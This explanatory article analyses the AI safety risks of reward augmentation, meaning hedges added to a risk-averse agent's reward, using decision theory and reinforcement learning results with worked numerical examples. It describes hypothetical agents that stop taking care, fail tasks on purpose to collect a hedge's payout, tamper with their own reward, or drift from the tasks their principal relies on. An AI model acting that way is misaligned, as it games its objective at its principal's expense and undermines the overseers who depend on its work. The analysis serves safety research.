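# Agents that hedge their own objective: the safety risks of reward augmentation

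## Rewards, risk aversion and what it means to hedge an objective

A hedge is a deal that offsets the gains and losses of something one already has. A farmer who agrees today on a price for next year's harvest has hedged against a fall in the market, but gives up the extra income if the market rises. *Hedging as Reward Augmentation in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Bhattacharjya and Marinescu, 2022) extends the idea beyond finance. It argues that any decision maker who dislikes risk, human or machine, can gain by adding a new source of reward that is high when the existing rewards are low. It calls this reward augmentation. The paper says at the end that reward augmentation may carry risks for AI safety, but does not work out what they are.

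Working them out requires some terms from reinforcement learning and decision analysis, which sometimes use different words for the same thing.

### Agents, rewards and principals

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly acts on an environment and observes the result. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good that step was. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over all chance outcomes. Saying that such an agent prefers one thing to another means only that its policy picks the first over the second.

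The reward can be measured in any unit. Dollars and points are common, and Bhattacharjya and Marinescu apply their method to a supply chain where the unit is days of delivery time.

Somebody has to write an agent's reward function, and the agent then acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Who the principal is matters for risk, but Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this is often unclear. A self-driving car might act for its owner, or for the manufacturer or regulator who decides how thousands of such cars drive.

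### Why most agents ignore risk

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral, meaning it compares options only by their average return. In a simple example from *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025), one option returns zero for certain and the other returns 1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. A risk-neutral agent has no preference between them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a sure 5 with a half-chance of 11 and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so a risk-neutral agent takes it, though many people would not. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and may accept a lower average for certainty.

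Thoma argues that the standard way of building artificial agents makes them risk neutral by default, because designers specify an objective and then program or train the agent to maximise its expected value. She imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. A risk-neutral centre always tries for the three, since an average of 1.5 lives beats one, and it would still do so if the chance of success fell to 34%. Thoma thinks that many people would save the one, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. But she also argues that a regulator who sets the rule for many such choices has good reason to want risk neutrality, because luck evens out over many cases and the neutral rule almost certainly has better results.

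A designer generally cannot make an agent cautious just by writing a different reward function, because an ordinary reward function scores each step by itself, while caution concerns the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function can reproduce the usual risk-averse transformations of a return, including the exponential one described below, across every possible course of events. Their proof assumes that a reward loses no more than half its weight for each step it lies in the future, which is true of nearly all practical systems. Designers therefore have to add caution separately, usually through a utility function.

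### Utility and the certain equivalent

A utility function takes the total reward v and gives a number u(v) that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. The agent then maximises the average of u(v) instead of the average of v. If the curve of u flattens as v grows, a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds, and the agent is risk-averse. The form that recurs throughout this subject is the exponential one:

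u(v) = 1 − exp(−v/ρ)

ρ is the agent's risk tolerance, in the same units as the reward. The larger it is, the straighter the curve and the closer the agent comes to ignoring risk. The standard measure of risk aversion at a given reward v is −u″(v)/u′(v). For this function it equals 1/ρ, so the agent's caution stays the same as its reward grows. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

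Utilities have no natural unit, so decision analysts convert them back into reward by computing the certain equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as its uncertain situation. For exponential utility, it is −ρ times the natural logarithm of the average of exp(−v/ρ). Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) note in *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* that exponential utility is the only risk-averse utility function for which the value of any change in the agent's situation is the certain equivalent with the change minus the certain equivalent without it. This convenience explains why the exponential form is so popular.

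Bhattacharjya and Marinescu illustrate all this with a bet. Two players toss a coin to decide whether they will fence or play golf, and the loser pays the winner $1,000. The first player has a 90% chance of winning at fencing and a 30% chance at golf. Before the toss, then, her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%, and her average gain is 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $200. Her risk tolerance is $3,000. The calculation runs as follows:

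- Winning has a utility of 1 − exp(−1/3), which is 0.2835.
- Losing has a utility of 1 − exp(1/3), which is −0.3956.
- The average utility, weighting these by 60% and 40%, is 0.011836.
- The certain equivalent is −3,000 × ln(1 − 0.011836), which is $35.72.

She would exchange the bet for a cheque of $35.72, giving up about $164 of average winnings to avoid the risk. Her certain equivalent depends heavily on her risk tolerance, ρ. It would be about $151 if ρ were $10,000 and about minus $269 if ρ were $1,000, in which case she would pay up to about $269 to get out of a bet that she would profit from on average.

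### A hedge as a new reward

Bhattacharjya and Shachter give the simplest example of a hedge. Suppose an agent owns a deal that pays $50 on heads and costs $50 on tails, and somebody offers it the same deal with heads and tails reversed. Each deal averages zero, but a risk-averse agent values either one alone at less than zero and would refuse it even for free. With exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $100, that value is about minus $12. Together, the two deals always add up to zero, so an agent that already owns one should pay up to about $12 for the other.

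A hedge like this, whose average payout is zero, is called a balanced hedge. It doesn't benefit a risk-neutral agent, because it doesn't change the agent's average reward.

Decision analysts draw such situations as influence diagrams, in which ovals stand for uncertain events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what depends on what, and an arrow into a rectangle means that the decision maker learns the fact at the arrow's start before choosing. One of the diagrams in Bhattacharjya and Marinescu describes an oil prospector. A rectangle represents the decision whether to drill, and a diamond represents the prospector's profit, which depends on that decision, the oil price and the amount of oil in the ground. Another oval represents the share price of airlines, which tends to fall when the oil price rises but has no effect on the prospector's profit.

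They define a hedge as a new reward node whose payout depends only on one or more uncertain events in the diagram. In the prospector's diagram, the hedge is a second diamond with an arrow running into it from the airline oval. It represents buying airline shares, which tend to do well when oil is cheap and the wells earn little. They compare hedging with two older operations on the same diagrams, which give the agent information about an event before it decides or control over an event that chance used to settle. They calculate a hedge's value from certain equivalents, using one version of the formulas if the agent keeps its old policy and another if it chooses a new best policy once the reward is in place, which is called re-optimisation. With re-optimisation, a hedge can change what the agent does as well as how well off it is.

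### The warning of 2022

Bhattacharjya and Marinescu say very little about safety. In their survey of related work, they mention that badly designed AI systems can behave harmfully, for example when an agent gets high reward without completing its intended goals. In the conclusion, they write that "there may be risks of reward augmentation, for instance to AI safety". They add that a hedge may have very important side effects, and that a modeller who leaves them out may bring about undesirable results. Their one example is a company that may lose its shareholders' confidence if outsiders see it hedging actively. They close by urging readers not to neglect these risks.

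The paper gives no mechanism by which a hedging AI system would do harm, and none of its experiments tests for one. The passage may be partly a response to the checklist at NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, which asks authors whether they discussed negative effects on society. The company example doesn't provide a mechanism either, since the trouble there comes from people who watch the hedge, and the company itself need not behave any differently. The example does point to a weakness in the method, because the diagram omits the shareholders' reaction and so a calculation of the hedge's value leaves it out.

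### Three things with one name

The phrase "reward augmentation" covers at least three arrangements, all of which can be illustrated with an ice-cream seller. She works on commission from a van someone else owns, and she earns well on sunny days but little on rainy ones.

She might buy an insurance policy that pays her on rainy days. This is a hedge in the world, the kind Bhattacharjya and Marinescu mainly have in mind. The extra money comes from a third party, and her agreement with the van's owner does not change.

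Or the owner might add a rainy-day payment to her contract, in which case the designer of the incentive has added a term to it. Reinforcement learning researchers have long done this, mostly to make learning easier, and call it reward shaping. Murphy describes how it can go wrong. A soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

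Or the seller, who keeps the accounts, might quietly add a rainy-day payment for herself, in which case the agent has changed its own reward.

All three could pay her the same sum on the same days. They would also look the same in an influence diagram, each a new diamond with an arrow from the weather, because the notation doesn't show who added the diamond or whether the owner agreed to it. This omission is serious for safety because an owner can remove a payment they added if it makes the seller lazy, but can't even allow for insurance they have never heard of.

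Reward hacking and reward tampering are often confused. Reward hacking is obtaining high reward without doing the intended task. Murphy attributes it to a reward function that fails to capture what the user wanted, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because nobody specified otherwise. The soccer agent is a smaller example. In both cases, the scoring works exactly as its designer wrote it. Reward tampering is obtaining high reward by changing the process that computes or delivers it, as the soccer agent would if it broke into the scoring program and raised its own total. A better reward function is a reasonable answer to hacking, but it doesn't help against an agent that can overwrite the reward function. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu list hacking, tampering, gaming and corruption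 together without distinguishing them.

The seller's false entry in the accounts is tampering. Her insurance is neither hacking nor tampering as long as she keeps selling ice cream. But if the policy pays so well that she stays at home whenever it is cloudy, she gets her income without doing the job. That is hacking by any reasonable reading, even though she broke no rule and did not falsify the accounts. Economists use the term moral hazard for the milder and more common case in which insurance makes people take less care over the outcome. A hedge can also be so large that its holder comes out ahead when the bad event happens, which is called over-hedging. An ice-cream seller cannot make it rain, but an AI agent may well be able to influence the event on which its hedge pays.

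### The question

Most reinforcement learning agents are risk-neutral, so they gain nothing from a balanced hedge. That could change, because some researchers are building risk-averse learning algorithms for finance, health care and autonomous systems. Udovichenko and colleagues, for example, replace the average return in the agent's objective with its certain equivalent. Others want risk aversion for safety. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It argues that if such a system turned out to have bad aims, it would often accept a modest payment where a less risk-averse system would gamble on rebellion. A system with those preferences could also gain from a hedge.

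Several kinds of evidence bear on how a risk-averse agent might act unexpectedly once it, or its designer, has added a reward that is high when its other rewards are low. We can use decision theory and reinforcement learning theory to derive what an ideal agent would do, including whether it would rewrite its own reward. That depends largely on whether it judges the rewritten future by its current reward function (current-reward optimisation) or by the one it would have afterwards. Experiments with trained systems show how closely real agents follow the theory, and measurements of language models' risk attitudes bear on whether they would value a hedge at all. Incidents with deployed AI systems are harder to interpret because nobody set them up to answer this question. By far the longest record comes from people and firms that hedge their own pay and profits, usually under the oversight of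 a principal who wants to predict their behaviour.

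## Decision theory: how a hedge changes what an agent does

An ideal agent accepts a hedge if the hedge raises the certain equivalent of its situation, and then follows the best policy with the hedge in place. Much of the danger comes from designing a hedge on the assumption that the agent will behave as before, and then letting it choose its policy again. This mixes the two versions of Bhattacharjya and Marinescu's formulas.

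### The value of a hedge

Writing CE for certain equivalent, they define the value of hedging of a new reward as:

value of hedging = CE(old and new rewards together) − CE(old rewards) − CE(new reward alone)

The last term subtracts what the new reward would be worth by itself, leaving only the benefit of the combination. Without that term, the formula gives what they call the value of the augmented reward, which is how much better off the agent is for having it.

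They illustrate the difference by extending their coin-toss bet. After the coin picks fencing or golf, each player may now add a second $1,000 game in the other sport. The first player values either game alone at $35.72 and the two together at about $202, because winning at her strong game often makes up for losing at her weak one. The value of hedging is therefore about $130. The second player values either game alone at −$350.63 and the two together at −$601.04. Two unrelated games would total −$701.26, so the value of hedging is again positive, at about $100. But adding the second game still leaves this player $250 worse off, so they should refuse it. An agent deciding whether to accept a hedge should look at the value of the augmented reward rather than the value of hedging.

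If the agent keeps its old policy, hedging has zero value in two important cases. The first is when the agent is risk-neutral, whatever the new reward is. The second is when the agent has exponential utility and the new reward is independent of its existing rewards, because the agent's certain equivalent for the sum of two independent amounts is the sum of their separate certain equivalents. For example, the value drops to zero if the players toss the coin again to choose the second game.

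These results can fail for other utility functions. If the first player has logarithmic utility and starts with $5,000, the unrelated second game has a hedging value of $79.78. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu attribute this to wealth effects, where a gain from one game changes how much the other game's risk matters to her. The results can also fail if the agent may choose a new policy.

### The perfect hedge

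An agent looking for hedges needs to know which events are worth hedging and what the ideal payouts would be. The perfect hedge on an event X is the balanced hedge, depending on X alone, that raises the agent's certain equivalent the most. For a CARA agent that keeps its old policy, Bhattacharjya and Shachter proved that it has a simple form:

r*(x) = E[CE(X)] − CE(x)

CE(x) is what the agent's situation is worth to the agent after it learns that the event's outcome is x, and E[CE(X)] is the average of CE(x) over all possible outcomes. The hedge takes from the good outcomes and adds to the bad ones until the agent is equally well off in every outcome. The hedge is worth E[CE(X)] minus the agent's original certain equivalent.

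The formula holds because the best hedge makes an extra dollar add the same utility in every outcome. If a dollar added more utility in one outcome than in another, the agent could gain by shifting some of the hedge's payout towards the first outcome without changing the average payout. With exponential utility, the utility of an extra dollar in outcome x is proportional to exp(−(CE(x) + r(x))/ρ), so CE(x) + r(x) must be the same in every outcome. The payouts average zero, so this constant value is E[CE(X)].

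In the oil prospector example, drilling is worth $38.99 million to him. A perfect hedge on the amount of oil in the ground would add $7.68 million, one on the oil price $3.26 million and one on airline shares $1.61 million. If he keeps his policy, no deal that depends only on a given event is worth more to him than its average payout plus the value of the perfect hedge on that event. Bhattacharjya and Shachter, who use the price of gold where this example uses airline shares, consider a contract that costs $50 million, pays $100 million if gold is cheap and loses $50 million if gold is expensive. Its average payout is $43 million, so the prospector should pay at most $44.61 million for it and can reject it at $50 million without further analysis.

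They also warn that the old policy may no longer be the best one once the hedge is in place, in which case the formula can understate the hedge's value. They consider the formula ideal when there are no decisions left to make.

### The bar on events the agent can influence

Bhattacharjya and Marinescu also define the perfect hedge for an agent that re-optimises, but only for an event that is "not downstream of any decision". In an influence diagram, this means no chain of arrows leads from a decision to the event. They explain that without this restriction, a different policy might change the distribution of the hedge's payouts.

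They seem to have added this bar for a technical reason, but it matters a great deal for safety. Consider an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time and has a hedge that subtracts 1 from its reward when it succeeds and adds 9 when it fails. The hedge averages out to zero as long as the agent keeps trying. If the agent can fail on purpose, it gains 9 every time, or 900 with a hedge a hundred times larger. Without the bar, a bigger hedge would always be better, so there would be no perfect hedge.

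The formula for a fixed policy does not have this restriction. It applies to any uncertain event in the diagram, including those the agent can influence, because an agent that keeps its policy does not use its influence. It is also much easier to compute, since ordinary software for probabilistic models can evaluate it. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu describe the re-optimised version as a harder problem that needs future work. A designer who wants an agent to find its own hedges would naturally use the easier formula. If the agent then plans again with the hedge in place, the assumption of a fixed policy is false, and the calculation does not detect this.

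In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that a diagram with a single decision allows for an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a reward. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence users' opinions, which influence clicks, so the system may have a reason to manipulate opinions. They also note that a policy can affect a variable as a side effect, and that there is no incentive to control the variable if no path runs from it to a reward. A hedge adds an arrow from an event to a reward. If the event is downstream of the agent's decision, this completes a path, and something the agent used to affect only as a side effect becomes a way to earn reward.

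The test shows only that an incentive can exist, not how strong it is, and it requires a correct diagram. But it also suggests a fix. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original tastes, so that the recommender gains nothing by changing those tastes. Similarly, a hedge could be based on a related quantity that the agent cannot influence.

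The bar on hedging against events downstream of a decision also depends on the diagram being complete. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu analyse a supply chain whose diagram has 18 uncertain events and no decisions, so no event can be downstream of a decision. With a risk tolerance of 10 days, the perfect hedge is worth 6.0 days of delivery time for natural disasters, 1.9 for geopolitical instability and 0.37 for the bankruptcy of the contract manufacturer. The company cannot cause an earthquake, but it may well have some influence over whether a manufacturer that relies on its orders goes bankrupt, and the diagram leaves this out.

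### Bolder choices

A hedge can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no influence over the event. The examples in this and the next two subsections all use invented numbers and a CARA agent with a risk tolerance of 100.

Suppose an agent can take 50 for certain or make an investment that returns 120 if the market rises (60% probability) and −40 if it falls. The investment averages 56, but its certain equivalent is only 25.2, so the agent takes the 50. Now somebody gives the agent a balanced hedge that costs it 40 if the market rises and pays it 60 if the market falls. The hedge applies whichever option the agent chooses.

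| | If the market rises (60%) | If it falls (40%) | Certain equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount, no hedge | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| Investment, no hedge | 120 | −40 | 25.2 |
| Sure amount with hedge | 10 | 110 | 39.1 |
| Investment with hedge | 80 | 20 | 51.6 |

The agent now invests, because the hedge has turned the sure amount into a gamble and removed most of the risk from the investment. If the agent had been bound to keep its old policy, the hedge would have lowered its certain equivalent from 50 to 39.1, and the agent should have refused it. Since the agent can choose again, it gains 1.6. The perfect hedge for an agent that invests costs 64 if the market rises and pays 96 if it falls, which guarantees a total of 56, 6 more than the original sure amount.

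Economists have studied this effect in firms for decades. In the standard model, a risk-averse firm that is unsure of its selling price produces less than a firm that ignores risk. If it can sell in advance at a fair price, it produces as much as the firm that ignores risk. *The Competitive Firm under both Input and output Price Uncertainties* extends the model to firms that are also unsure of their material costs, and again finds that access to derivatives markets raises the firm's optimal output.

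Shareholders would usually welcome this, because the bolder choice has the higher average. In the example, a principal who cares only about the average gains 6 when the agent switches. But if the principal made the agent risk-averse as a precaution, as Forethought proposes for AI systems that might have bad aims, a hedge can undo that precaution without changing the agent's utility function. The hedge also covers only the agent's own reward. If the gamble harms other people when it fails, they still bear the harm, and the agent is now more willing to risk it.

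### Less care

The effects are worse if the agent can influence the event. Suppose a task gives the agent a reward of 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent succeeds 60% of the time if it is careless. Taking care raises this to 90% but subtracts 10 from its reward. Careful work has a certain equivalent of 74.1 and careless work 47.7, so the agent takes care.

The fixed-policy formula gives the perfect hedge for the careful agent. Without the hedge, the agent's total is 90 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, which averages 80. The hedge therefore subtracts 10 on success and adds 90 on failure. A careful agent now gets 80 in either case, an apparent improvement of 5.9. But a careless agent gets 90 in either case, because it avoids the 10 that care takes off its total and the hedge makes up for any failure. The agent therefore stops taking care, and its success rate falls from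 90% to 60%.

The seller of the hedge expected to break even but also loses, paying out 30 on average because the agent now fails four times as often. The agent is 15.9 better off than without the hedge, and most of that gain comes from the seller.

This is the classic form of moral hazard. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a 1972 article by the economists Ehrlich and Becker that traces it to the main effect of insurance, which is "to narrow the differences between incomes in different states". Without those differences, the insured person has less to gain from preventing the loss. The problem is much smaller if the insurer can see how careful people are and set the price accordingly. In the task above, a seller who could watch the agent would offer different terms for careless work. A fair full hedge for careless work takes 40 on success and pays 60 on failure, which leaves the agent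 with 60. Careful work, hedged on its own fair terms, leaves it with 80, so the agent would take care.

A smaller hedge also solves the problem here. If the agent gives up 6 on success and receives 54 on failure, careful work has a certain equivalent of 79.2 and careless work 76.0, so the agent still takes care. It gets 5.1 of the 5.9 that the perfect hedge seemed to offer. The agent stops taking care once the hedge's two payouts differ by about 69 or more. A designer who knows all these numbers can keep the difference below that threshold. Without them, it is hard to tell how close the hedge is to the threshold, where the agent's behaviour may change abruptly.

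The change in behavior can be abrupt even when the agent has more than two levels of care to choose from. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) studies a simple insurance market model in which the utility function and the effect of effort on accidents are both very well behaved. Effort can still jump as the terms of the policy change, and it need not move in one direction. An agent that behaves as before under small hedges is therefore only weak evidence of how it would behave under larger ones.

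Changes in behaviour caused by insurance can benefit the people insured. Health insurance leads people to use more medical care because they pay less for it themselves, and economists usually count this extra use as a cost to society. In *The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard*, Acquatella and Marone (2025) show that people's freedom to change what they do can be an important part of how insurance protects them, partly because it lets them make good use of the extra income they have when they are ill. But this argument is about what people do after the bad event has happened, so it gives no reason to welcome an agent that makes the bad event more likely.

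### When failure pays

A larger hedge can make the agent prefer to fail. Suppose the hedge on the same task pays 150 on failure and takes 16.67 on success. Like the other hedges in the table below, it is balanced for a careful agent. The table gives the agent's certain equivalent for each way of working and for failing on purpose, which costs the agent nothing.

| Hedge (success / failure) | Careful | Careless | Fails on purpose | Agent's best choice |
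|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 47.7 | 0 | Careful |
| −6 / +54 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 54 | Careful |
| −10 / +90 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 90 | Careless or failing on purpose |
| −16.67 / +150 | 78.3 | 105.0 | 150 | Failing on purpose |

The perfect hedge makes the agent indifferent between success and failure, so it has no reason to avoid failure even when it could do so without giving anything up. With the largest hedge, it earns 83.33 from a careless success and 150 from a failure, so it will fail deliberately if it can.

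The "Careful" column shows what a designer would calculate with the fixed-policy formula. By that measure, the largest hedge looks harmless, since it improves on having no hedge by 4.2 and is only slightly worse than the perfect one. An agent that plans to fail values the same hedge at 75.9 more than its original situation. An unusually high offer for a hedge may therefore be a warning sign. A CARA agent that intends to keep its policy should never pay more for a hedge than the average payout plus the value of the perfect hedge, which comes to 5.9 here. If it offers much more, it is probably planning to behave differently, unless it disagrees with the designer about the odds.

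Risk aversion explains why the agent would look for a hedge, but it doesn't cause the failure, because a risk-neutral agent holding any of these hedges would make much the same choices. Under the perfect hedge, careful work averages 80 and careless work averages 90, so a risk-neutral agent would also stop taking care. The theorem that a balanced hedge is worthless to a risk-neutral agent that re-optimises applies only to events that the agent's decisions cannot affect. If its decisions can affect the event, the hedge is balanced only under the old policy, and a risk-neutral agent can profit by leaving that policy.

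The same problem arises with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company that runs an internal market on whether it will release a product successfully. An employee who has bet against the release may have a reason to sabotage it. They study ways of paying for predictions that never reward actions the principal would not want, and find that with n participants, the principal must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as under an ordinary scheme. The participants they consider may have no stake in the event beyond what they are paid for their predictions. A hedger usually has another stake, which protects the principal as long as the hedge is smaller than that stake.

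### Effort drawn to the new reward

Bhattacharjya and Marinescu include one worked example in which re-optimisation changes what the agent does. An automated machine learning system has to choose between a high and a low setting, which affects how well it performs on several tasks. Its utility is the logarithm of its overall performance, which is the product of its performances on the separate tasks. It has already committed itself to two tasks and is considering a third as a possible hedge. The expected performances are:

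| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High setting | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Low setting | 1 | 2 | 7 |

For the first two tasks, the high setting is better because its product is 2 × 3 = 6, while the low setting's is 1 × 2 = 2. Including the third task leaves the high setting's product at 6 but raises the low setting's to 14, so the system switches to low.

For rewards that multiply, Bhattacharjya and Marinescu replace the subtractions in their formulas with divisions, so a value of 1 means no change. If the system had to stay with the high setting, adding the third task would multiply its certain equivalent by 0.61, so it should refuse. Because it can switch settings, the factor is 1.42 and it should accept. Anyone who assumed a fixed policy would wrongly conclude that the system has no reason to accept the new reward.

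They report that the value of hedging is 1 if the setting stays high and 0.33 with re-optimisation. They describe the lower figure as a reduction in the value from hedging, and comment that re-optimisation can affect such valuations in unexpected ways. The lower figure is also the expected performance on the two original tasks after the switch, as a share of what it was before. The formula divides the value of all three tasks by the best value of the original two, which needs the high setting, and by the best value of the third alone, which needs the low one. The third task contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator, so it cancels out and leaves 2 divided by 6. The switch raises the system's own valuation by 42%, but anyone who relies on the original tasks loses two thirds of the performance they expected.

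The third task is downstream of the choice of setting, so it would not qualify as a perfect hedge, which cannot depend on such events. But the example uses the formula for the value of a given reward, which does not include this restriction. As long as the setting stays high, the task even counts as a balanced hedge, because a hedge with rewards that multiply is balanced if its expected value is 1.

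The switch does not depend on risk aversion either. A risk-neutral system would prefer 14 to 6 and make the same choice, much as an employee with a well-paid second job might neglect the first. The choice is correct by the system's own objective, which is to maximise the total it was given. It causes harm because the principal, whose interests the diagram does not represent, still cares only about the first two tasks.

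### When a hedge leaves behaviour alone

A hedge does not change a CARA agent's later choices if the agent cannot influence the event and learns the outcome before making any decision. If the outcome is x, the hedge adds the same known amount, r(x), to every option. Because the agent is CARA, this changes every option's certain equivalent by r(x), so the order of the options stays the same.

In the investment example, the hedge changes the agent's choice only when the agent has to choose before it knows how the market has moved. If it already knows that the market has risen, investing gives it 120 rather than 50 without the hedge and 80 rather than 10 with it, so it invests either way. If it knows that the market has fallen, investing gives it −40 rather than 50 without the hedge and 20 rather than 110 with it, so it takes the sure amount either way. The agent's influence also matters, because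 the careful worker's decision about care changes how often the hedge pays out.

The agent also has to be CARA. Take an agent with logarithmic utility and savings of 100 that faces the original choice between a sure 50 and the investment, before it knows what the market will do. The investment is worth a sure 30.8 to this agent, so it takes the 50. If a hedge on some earlier event has already paid the agent 900, the investment is worth a sure 53.0 and the agent invests. The agent knows how the earlier event turned out and cannot influence it, but it chooses differently because it is richer. The same wealth effect keeps the ice-cream seller at home when her rain insurance has made her comfortable, and a CARA seller would not show it.

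A hedge also leaves a CARA agent's choices unchanged if the agent cannot influence its payoff and that payoff is unrelated to the agent's rewards, whatever the agent does. But a balanced hedge of this kind only adds risk, so a risk-averse agent would turn it down.

A hedge that meets the conditions can still be worth having if the agent takes it out before the event. A CARA ice-cream seller could buy rain insurance in the spring, check the weather each morning and open the van on exactly the same days as before, with a steadier income over the summer. Many useful hedges do not fit this pattern. The oil prospector has to decide whether to drill before he knows the oil price, so buying airline shares could well lead him to drill where he otherwise would not have.

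## Reinforcement learning theory: added rewards and measures of risk

A theorem from 1999 identifies exactly which rewards a designer can add to any environment without changing the best policies. None of these rewards can hedge against anything that happens after an episode starts. The theorem assumes a risk-neutral agent. For risk-averse agents, some popular measures of risk lead to strange behaviour even without added rewards.

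### Rewards that leave the best policies unchanged

Reward shaping can easily backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and −1 for every step. The designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it gets more reward by circling forever than by finishing. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

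The remedy is to take the 3 away again whenever the bicycle moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and the return is now the discounted total. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the bicycle gains 3 for going forward and loses 3 for going back. The loop then costs it 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

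Ng and colleagues proved two things about this form:

- If the added reward has this form, every policy that is optimal with it is also optimal without it, and vice versa.
- If the added reward does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it.

The theorem holds only if γ is below 1 or every episode eventually reaches a final state with no further rewards. Klassen notes that the added reward lowers the value of every policy from state s by exactly Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. This is useful because training rarely finds an optimal policy.

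Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward unchanged and using the potentials to set the agent's first estimates of how good each state is. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a hint about where to look, which the agent eventually replaces with what it learns.

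### Why these rewards cannot hedge

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀ and moves through s₁, s₂ and so on. In discounted terms, the added rewards are:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next. After N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) and Grześ's *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017) both show. If γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the episode never ends, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀).

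Every path from the same start therefore receives the same total added reward, which leaves the gap between the best and worst returns unchanged. A hedge has to raise low returns relative to high ones, so a reward of this form cannot hedge against anything that happens after the start.

Potential-based shaping can look like a hedge for a while. The investor's hedge in the previous section cost 40 if the market rose and paid 60 if it fell. A designer could try to copy this by giving the state "market has risen" a potential of −40, the state "market has fallen" a potential of 60, and all other states zero. With γ equal to 1, the agent receives a reward equal to the hedge's payout when the market moves. But it loses the 60 or regains the 40 as soon as it moves on to a state with zero potential, so the added rewards cancel out and its total return is not hedged.

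The starting state is an exception. If it is chosen at random, −Φ(s₀) can be higher for bad starts than for good ones, which hedges against a bad start. But because the agent cannot influence its starting state and knows it before acting, this hedge does not change a CARA agent's choices.

The theorem concerns average returns, but the cancellation happens on every path, so much of the result carries over to risk-averse agents. Adding the same constant to every return does not change how a CARA agent ranks its policies, but it can change the ranking for an agent with logarithmic utility. The logarithmic agent in the previous section, which began to invest after a windfall of 900, would do the same if the designer set Φ(s₀) to −900.

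Replacing an uncertain reward with its average can change how a risk-averse agent behaves, though it makes no difference to a risk-neutral one. Ma and Yu (2018) warn against this common practice in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a shop with an empty warehouse orders two items and earns 8, 0 or −8 depending on demand. The simplified model always gives a reward of 0, which keeps the average but removes the risk. Averaging would also erase a balanced hedge entirely, because its average payout is zero.

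More flexible potentials do not help either. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on every state visited so far, but the terms still cancel in the same way. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later researchers showed that a 2015 method for converting an arbitrary reward into potential form can change the optimal policy, so the method does not provide a hedge with a guarantee. Those researchers proposed shrinking the added reward until it has no effect by the end of training. That restores the guarantee, but the hedge would be gone by the time anybody used the agent.

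### What lies outside the guarantee

Any reward that does hedge against later events must therefore fall outside the theorem's safe form, so it may change the agent's behaviour. It won't necessarily do so, because the second half of the theorem guarantees only that a harmful environment exists, and the designer's environment may be a different one.

The careful worker in the previous section stopped taking care under the perfect hedge because care affected its chance of success. If the agent could not affect that chance, the hedge would add the same average reward to every policy, and a risk-neutral agent would behave as before. A hedge that looked harmless in training could therefore become harmful if the agent later gained influence over the hedged event, for example through a new tool.

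Designers often work without the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward terms generated by a language model and acknowledges that they lack it. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which course of events the agent prefers. Bonuses that the agent collects at every step are a more direct problem because they can favour longer episodes. A hedge that adds reward at every step while things are going badly has the same flaw, since it rewards the agent for prolonging the bad period.

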